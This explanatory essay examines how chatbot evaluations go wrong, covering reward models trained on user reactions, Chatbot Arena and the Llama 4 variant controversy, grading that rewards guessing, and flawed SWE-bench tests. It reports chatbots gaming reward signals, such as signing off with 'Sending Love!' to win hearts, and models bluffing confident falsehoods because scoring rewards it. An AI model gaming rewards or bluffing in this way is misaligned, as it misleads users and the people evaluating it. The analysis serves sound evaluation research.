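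Companies have also trained models on reactions from real users, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Meta, where chatbot users can mark a reply with a heart and do so for about one message in a thousand. A reward model trained on these hearts was good at predicting which of ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them optimised for hearts, users would like. The correlation between its scores and the change in hearts was 0.95.

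When Meta optimised a chatbot for heart reactions from users, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts in a live test, but reward models trained on annotators' judgements scored it lower for helpfulness and safety. A milder version gained 9.7% more hearts and lost little helpfulness. The researchers also saw models end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. This kind of gaming is rather harmless, and the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot told more falsehoods.

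*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on developing chatbots in production, describes a similar problem with thumbs-up signals. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a reward model trained on their clicks scored long answers above useful questions. The developers stopped using such signals as a direct training reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

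Real ratings also give some support to the worry about harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or replacing their judgement. Among the conversations that users rated, those flagged as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favour such conversations, though the finding doesn't prove that the users were harmed or that anyone trained a model on the ratings.

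## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: ranking models by votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, ranks AI models by votes that any visitor can cast. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported that the site had collected more than 240,000 votes after several months. The site's operators called themselves LMSYS, then LMArena, and have used the name Arena since early 2026.

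The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and puts the results on a scale like that of chess ratings. Leaving ties aside, a lead of 20 points means voters are expected to prefer the higher-rated model 53% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. The fit can also compare two models that were never paired, by using their results against shared opponents.

Laboratories had good reasons to care about this ranking. Multiple-choice tests resembled real use less and less, while the Arena's visitors asked whatever they liked and brought new questions every day. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that "billions of dollars of investment" were being evaluated on the Arena's scores.

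### The Llama 4 launch

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it in second place. But the experimental version was not the one released for download, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder (2025).

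The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than the other models', and they often used emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also said they were changing their rules.

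Meta had partly disclosed the difference by including "Experimental" in the model's name on the site, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the free model. Meta told the press that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

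Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun isn't a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own company and had not run the group that built Llama 4, but his account fits what the operators had found.

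The released model was reasonably good. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was then tracking, using an index built from many benchmarks.

### The best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published three weeks after the launch, used about 5,800 battles collected between January and March 2025 to identify which companies had entered the unnamed models. In the months before the launch, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, and Google had 10. The site published scores only for versions that companies released, so a company could test many variants and release the one that voters liked best, leaving the other scores unpublished. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

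Even if all 27 variants are equally good, the winner's rating will be too high, because every rating includes some luck. For two evenly matched models, a win rate measured from $n$ votes has a standard error of $50/\sqrt n$ percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt n}$$

or 10 points after 1,200 votes. This ignores ties and differences between opponents, but it comes close to the site's own margins. The top model in November 2026 had 4,262 votes and a margin of ±10 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the ranking. The formula gives a 95% margin of ±10.4.

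The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. So if 27 identical variants each receive 1,200 votes, the top score should be about 20 points too high. The table gives the expected excess for other cases.

| Identical variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 27,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
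| 10 | 15 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 23 points | 14 points | 5 points |

A model with 20 more points is preferred only slightly more often, but it can rank much higher. In that November 2026 ranking, the top ten models were within 26 points of each other, and an extra 20 points would have lifted the tenth model to second place.

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The operators replied that the margins overlap, and they are right. Each score has a margin of about ±21, so the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 15 and is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish can exploit that noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models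 in between.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points from 10. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how widely the researchers assumed the variants to differ. Its own calculation, which is the better estimate of the gain from luck alone, gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

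They also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If luck added 20 points to the winning variant's score over its first 1,200 votes, pooling those votes with 1,200 new ones would halve the expected excess to 10 points. After 10,800 new votes, it would be 2 points. Counting only the new votes would remove it at once. But the launch-day headline is based on the early score, which still includes the full excess.

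Fresh votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. Suppose the 27 variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10. The winner then scores about 28 points above the average variant, of which 14 are luck and 14 are real. Arena counts the real part as a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". But the real part only shows that voters prefer the winning variant, which may be because it reasons better or just because it uses more emoticons.

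Willison was disappointed that the operators' first replies did not address how companies choose which scores to publish. The operators had stressed that the site publishes only the released model's score, but this lets a company hide the variants that scored poorly. He wanted a footnote beside the top model listing how many variants its maker had tried and how each had scored.

### Who gets the votes and prompts

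Companies also get data from the battles. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt visitors send it, but the maker of a model hosted by someone else could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

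The operators answered that open models' share was 40.9% by their statistics. Singh and colleagues' figure is close to that, at 38.6%, if it includes another 41 models whose makers also publish the code or data behind them, which they count separately at 8.9%. Part of the imbalance was also stated policy. When the site chose which models to show, an earlier version of LMArena's rules gave the ten highest-rated models three times the usual weight and gave models still collecting their first 3,000 votes five times the usual weight.

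The prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

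| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's 112% gain is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. GPT-4o judged the test, with no human voters, so Arena is right that the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The result still shows that a model can get much better at winning a judge's approval on Arena-style prompts without getting any better at a knowledge test. Laboratories can also benefit from the conversations without training on them, by using them to decide what other data to collect.

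Removing models from the site can distort the rankings in a less obvious way. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in battles, though the operators listed only 47 as retired. Comparing models through shared opponents works only if the opponents faced similar tasks. When the researchers retired one of four models halfway through a simulation, while the mix of tasks was changing, the final order came out different.

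### Correcting for style

Most of what distinguished the experimental Maverick was style, and the operators had been trying to take style out of the ratings since August 2024. LMSYS (2024) counted four features of every answer: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Where the ordinary fit uses only the difference between two models' ratings, $r_A-r_B$, the corrected one uses

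$$r_A-r_B+\sum_k\beta_k\,(x_{A,k}-x_{B,k})$$

where $x_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer and $\beta_k$ is how much voters turn out to like it. The fit estimates the ratings and the $\beta$s together.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes more and wins 57% of their battles. The ordinary fit puts that model 49 points ahead. If voters favour longer answers by that much across the whole site, whichever model wrote them, the corrected fit attributes all 49 points to length and rates the two models equally. In practice, length mattered far more than the other three features. Once LMSYS corrected for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

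The correction can only cover features that someone has thought to measure. It began with four, and in 2025 the operators added the number of emojis in an answer and its emotional tone, from very negative to very positive. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, caution that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Length may also go together with better answers. A correction for length treats a padded answer the same as one that explains something the shorter answer left out.

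According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style also affected votes differently for models that search the web, so the operators went back to uncorrected ratings for those models in August 2025.

Without the correction, voters' preference for Meta's custom version is clear. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the ranking code, includes an example that fits ordinary ratings to votes published in July 2025. The experimental Maverick ranks ninth in that example, and a lucky draw from 27 variants wouldn't explain so high a rank. Voters did prefer its answers, and more votes of the same kind would only have measured that preference more precisely.

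### Mistakes that voters don't see

Collecting more votes or correcting for style doesn't help when voters can't tell which answer is true. People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, and they can vote without looking it up. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

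Accuracy can have little effect on a model's ranking. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, so the first makes half as many mistakes. If voters always checked the answers, and chose at random when both were right or both wrong, the better model would win 55% of battles and lead by 35 points. If they checked in only one battle out of ten and chose at random in the rest, it would win 50.5% and lead by about 3.5 points, well under the 49 points that the wordy model gained in the earlier example. Nobody knows how often voters on the site check answers, and the rate must differ a lot between subjects, since people can run a program they asked for but probably won't research an answer about a medieval treaty.

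Many voters will also favour an answer that agrees with them, as people did in the studies of sycophancy.

### The case for votes

LMArena, which runs the Arena, calls it "a positive thing" when tests before release and Arena data help a model suit the tastes of millions of people. This is a fair point for many uses of chatbots, such as writing a joke or a wedding speech, where people's approval is a large part of what makes the result good. In a conference presentation, Singh and colleagues, who are critics of the Arena, also call large-scale evaluation by users a valuable signal when it is "done right".

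The point applies less well to people unlike the voters. Singh and colleagues note that the site attracts developers, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Voters also judge an answer within minutes, often without having to rely on it.

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, suggested looking at what people pay for instead. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models, publishes how much text each model handles. Its users have real tasks and often their own private tests, and a bad choice costs them money. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model on OpenRouter but ranked around 20th on Chatbot Arena. Usage is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on price and, as Willison notes, one very large customer could change the whole ranking.

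### The ranking in 2026

The site is now a business. LMArena announced in January 2026 that it had raised $150 million, which suggests that its investors still think the ranking matters.

Arena's rules now cover the Llama 4 case. If a company wants a launch-day score for an unreleased model, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires written confirmation that the tested model and the released one are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. A score based on votes from before the release is labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive to correct for most of the luck in the earlier score. But companies may still test several variants in private, and Arena still gives them the results and the conversation data. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants or the losing scores.

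Since November 2025, the site has shown the range of ranks that a model could plausibly hold alongside its place in the list. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, give or take 10, and the second model had 1520, give or take 5, so their order was uncertain. IT之家 notes that the ranking reflects voters' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

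Dishonest votes remain a risk, especially for new models, which have fewer votes. By the same arithmetic as before, 100 fake wins would raise a model with 4,262 votes by about 8 points, more than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead, but would raise a model with 84,000 votes by less than half a point. A cheat would have to go through many battles to get the right model 100 times, and recognise it each time, most simply by asking its name. Arena discards conversations in which users try to get a model to identify itself, which make up less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also removed voters with statistically anomalous patterns, but it doesn't say how much cheating gets through.

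Arena also runs separate leaderboards for specific kinds of work, and their rankings can differ from the main one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh on the main leaderboard that week but first for web development, where voters can try the finished page. It also led the agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026 and ranks models partly by what happens during a task, such as whether the user has to correct them.

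These newer measures can also go wrong. One of them, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and a model that got everything right the first time earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to include every turn that can be judged.

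## Right-or-wrong grading and the reward for guessing

Voters on Chatbot Arena often can't tell which of two answers is true. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by marking each reply against an answer key. But even if every mark is correct, the less trustworthy of two models can score higher, because a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" usually get the same mark.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence, partly because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

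### Why guessing pays

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, and the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right. Then

$$\text{expected score for guessing}=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$$

$$\text{score for abstaining}=0$$

Guessing is therefore better whenever there is any chance of being right, however small.

Over a whole test, the gains from guessing add up. Suppose two models each know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, so it gets 60 right and none wrong. The second guesses on those 40 and is right one time in ten, so it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the model that guessed higher.

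The scoring rule itself ranks the worse conduct higher here, even though the questions didn't leak, the answer key is correct, and no rater was swayed by a confident tone. In Neth's terms, accuracy is a proxy that omits restraint, and maximising it drives abstention to zero, just as maximising happiness drove beauty to zero in his example.

### A stated price for mistakes

Kalai and colleagues propose to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score for answering becomes

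$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

With $t=0.75$, the model loses 3 points for a mistake (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). If it is 60% confident in an answer, the expected score for answering is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence the expected score is $+0.6$, so it should answer. A benchmark can produce the same incentives without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a mistake.

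Exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add to this practice by stating the penalty in the question. Otherwise, harsher penalties will favour more cautious models, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. They also want the rule in well-known benchmarks, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of other tests reward guessing.

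### Where the false answers come from

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of errors such as false birthdays to pretraining rather than scoring. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. Their theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

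The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. It doesn't imply that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers try to teach something like this restraint after pretraining, so a scoring rule that penalises restraint matters at that stage.

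### What the benchmarks credit

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions) and SWE-bench, which gives a faulty program the same score as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade chatbot replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4.

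Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests do give credit for abstaining. But companies quote many of these ten when they launch models, so the sample covers scores that developers have reason to care about.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers and few wrong ones. The older o4-mini got 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

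The newer model might have known less. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument. They ran a similar comparison twice, the second time telling the models to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
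| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Once both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right.

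The comparison is also weak evidence against the paper's explanation. GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions even though the leading benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so a company can resist that incentive. The proof shows which behaviour scores best, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing those scores.

### Does stating the price help?

The *Nature* paper also tested whether scoring by accuracy discourages a known remedy for hallucination. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results when the question mentioned no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

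| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the mistakes but lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With a penalty of one point per mistake stated in the question, the check raised all four models' scores.

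Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helped when they stated in the question that mistakes carried no penalty. But there they used a different procedure, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The result shows that a second attempt can improve a guess, but not that the same procedure helps under every grading rule.

Stating the one-point penalty, without the check, raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check. Each would have done better by never answering, because they were too sure of their answers to abstain often enough.

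### Benchmarks that deduct for mistakes

Two months after the 2025 paper, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, because answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

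In early results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The ranking depended on the measure. At the launch, shortly before Gemini 3 Pro was added, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

By December 2026 the best net score was 67, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The improvement is probably larger than the two numbers suggest, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Much of the improvement comes from knowledge, since Fable answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly and abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 9%. So when Fable doesn't answer correctly,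 it still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or answers partially.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, gives wrong answers to only 4.2% of the questions it doesn't get right, the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% right, as Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Its net score is lower than Fable's, but if each mistake lost nine points instead of one, the same answers would give Fable about −29 and Gemini at least 24. (The models might answer differently if they knew of such a penalty.) Which model is more reliable therefore depends on how much a mistake harms the user.

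The hallucination rate alone is no better a target, because a model can lower it by refusing to answer. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, even though it has only about a billion parameters and little factual knowledge.

The proposal to change the main scoreboards has partly succeeded. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that give no credit for abstaining, and added AA-Omniscience, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. In version 5.0, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*.

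With this combination, a rule meant to discourage guessing can also penalise correct answers. A model with Fable's results earns 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.1 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in all. Suppose it now answers one more question in a hundred correctly instead of abstaining. It earns 8.0 points for accuracy, but its 12 wrong answers are now a larger share of the 20 questions it doesn't get right, so its points for avoiding hallucination fall to 2.0 and its total drops to 10.00. The effect is tiny and applies only to some mixtures of right and wrong answers.

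### Training with credit for doubt

Reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gave one point for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

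The model still answered questions even though "I don't know" always earned full marks. A possible reason is that the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor and reduces only those of wrong answers.

Suppose a model starts out 60% likely to answer a question correctly, 35% likely to get it wrong and 5% likely to abstain. If training removes all the wrong answers, the model will be right 92% of the time and abstain 8% of the time. On a harder question, where it starts at 1% right, 94% wrong and 5% abstaining, it will abstain 83% of the time. The pull towards the starting model limits how often it abstains, because without that pull a model that always abstained would earn the maximum reward.

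### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

Threshold scoring works only if a model can tell an answer that is 60% likely to be right from one that is 90% likely. When a well-calibrated model is 75% confident in its answers, about 75% of them are right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. So the training that makes a model useful may also damage the confidence estimates that threshold scoring relies on.

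A model can be well calibrated without its stated confidence being useful. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a model can reach zero calibration error by always stating its average accuracy. If it is right 60% of the time, it can attach "60% sure" to every answer, but that doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. The study therefore also measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

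One way to reward honest confidence is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the expected value is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The expected Brier score is smallest when $c=p$, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. But a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, so the measure can't replace a count of right answers.

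*VB* (2026), a benchmark of true-or-false questions about what is visible in an image, is meant to close that loophole. A right answer scores the confidence the model stated, a wrong answer scores zero at any confidence, and abstaining scores 0.25. But this rule brings back the reward for bluffing. Overconfidence carries no penalty, so a model scores best by always claiming 100% confidence. With only two possible answers, even a random guess then has an expected score of 0.5, twice the credit for abstaining.

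### Tests that announce the rule, and users who don't

A model could also learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state one, so a good score under announced rules shows that a model can adjust its caution, but not how cautious it will be in an ordinary conversation. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that search documents before answering, doesn't tell them about its penalty. It deducts four points per mistake, so answering improves a product's expected score only when its confidence is above 80%. This measures the products' normal behaviour, but judges them by a standard that their makers never agreed to.

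Better benchmarks would also not remove the pressure from ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward model that favours long, confident text pushes a chatbot towards detailed fabrication. *I-CALM* (2026) cites findings that RLHF can amplify overconfident language. On a site like Chatbot Arena, "I don't know" would presumably lose to most plausible answers, even false ones.

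Users are sometimes right to want an answer, though. A bad guess does little harm to someone trying to remember the name of a film, but it may do a great deal to someone asking how many people a lift can carry. Often the most useful reply is a guess with a warning, such as "probably 1912, but check". Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining leave out such replies. A test with a threshold of 0.75 could deduct three points for a wrong year whether or not the reply included a warning.

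## SWE-bench: unit tests as the standard of correct code

Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so coding benchmarks usually run the code and check what it does instead of comparing it with a single stored answer. The best known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, released in 2023, which tests whether models can repair real open-source software and grades the repairs with unit tests.

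A confident tone can sway a voter on Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't affect the result of a unit test. A test can still reject code that works (a false fail) or accept code that doesn't (a false pass). OpenAI had helped make one version of SWE-bench the industry standard and then recommended its successor. Both kinds of error were common enough that OpenAI gave up on the two benchmarks within a five-month period in 2026.

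### How a task is built

Each task begins with a bug report or request that the maintainers of a Python project have already dealt with on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The programmer who fixed the problem submitted the new code together with tests for it, in what is called a pull request. SWE-bench gives the model the report and the project's code as it stood just before that fix. The model has to edit the files without seeing the tests.

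The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests should show whether the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so these should show whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example where a unit test works well as the standard of correct code. The function `kernS` crashed on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test checks that it now returns that formula, so any sensible repair passes.

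In another example, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they chose in a discussion that isn't available to the model. A model could reasonably make the setting work instead, but that solution would fail the test.

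To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if even one of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining 540 or so as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the bad tasks had been lowering models' scores.

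The screening was much better suited to finding false fails than false passes. Developers rated whether the report was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. They had no rating for tests that were too easy to satisfy, though they could mention this in a comment.

### The audit of February 2026

Eighteen months later, the best score on Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in half a year, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

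The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these 138 tasks, all of which had passed the 2024 screening. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests depend on a detail the model isn't told. A user asked for diagrams that take account of Python's type hints. The programmer who did the work named a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem correctly but gives its helper a different name fails, because the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

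In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests naturally collect, and not to the whole benchmark. Of the 138 tasks, it comes to 82. If the other 362 are sound, 82 of 500 tasks are faulty, or 16.4%. A model that wrote correct code every time, but had no inside knowledge of the tests and no luck in guessing their hidden demands, would stall at

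$$\frac{500-82}{500}=83.6\%$$

The best score of 80.9% was already within three points of this ceiling. Epoch AI's earlier *SWE-bench Verified* estimated a lower error rate of 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" as well.

Still, a model needn't have been near the ceiling on the sound tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Suppose a model scores 80% by solving 400 tasks, 31 of them faulty. It has then solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. A model that passed none of the faulty tasks would need to solve 96% of the sound ones to get the same score. So a model that is worse at programming can match the score of a better one if it has information about the tests that the task description doesn't give.

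### Models that know the fix

A model can get such knowledge from its training data. The 12 projects in SWE-bench are popular, and their code, bug reports, fixes and release notes are public. OpenAI warned in 2024 that internet text used to train models was likely to include them.

The tests for one task in Django, a framework for building websites, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a parameter of that name had been added around Django 4.1. A task set in the past is supposed to measure whether the model can work out the fix, but here the model recalled part of it. This isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, since a programmer who knows a later version of Django would remember the parameter too.

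To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only have got from training. A judge model rated how much of this detail the answers contained. When the rating was high, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away.

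All three models reproduced parts of known fixes. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task's description and wrote the exact condition that the human programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

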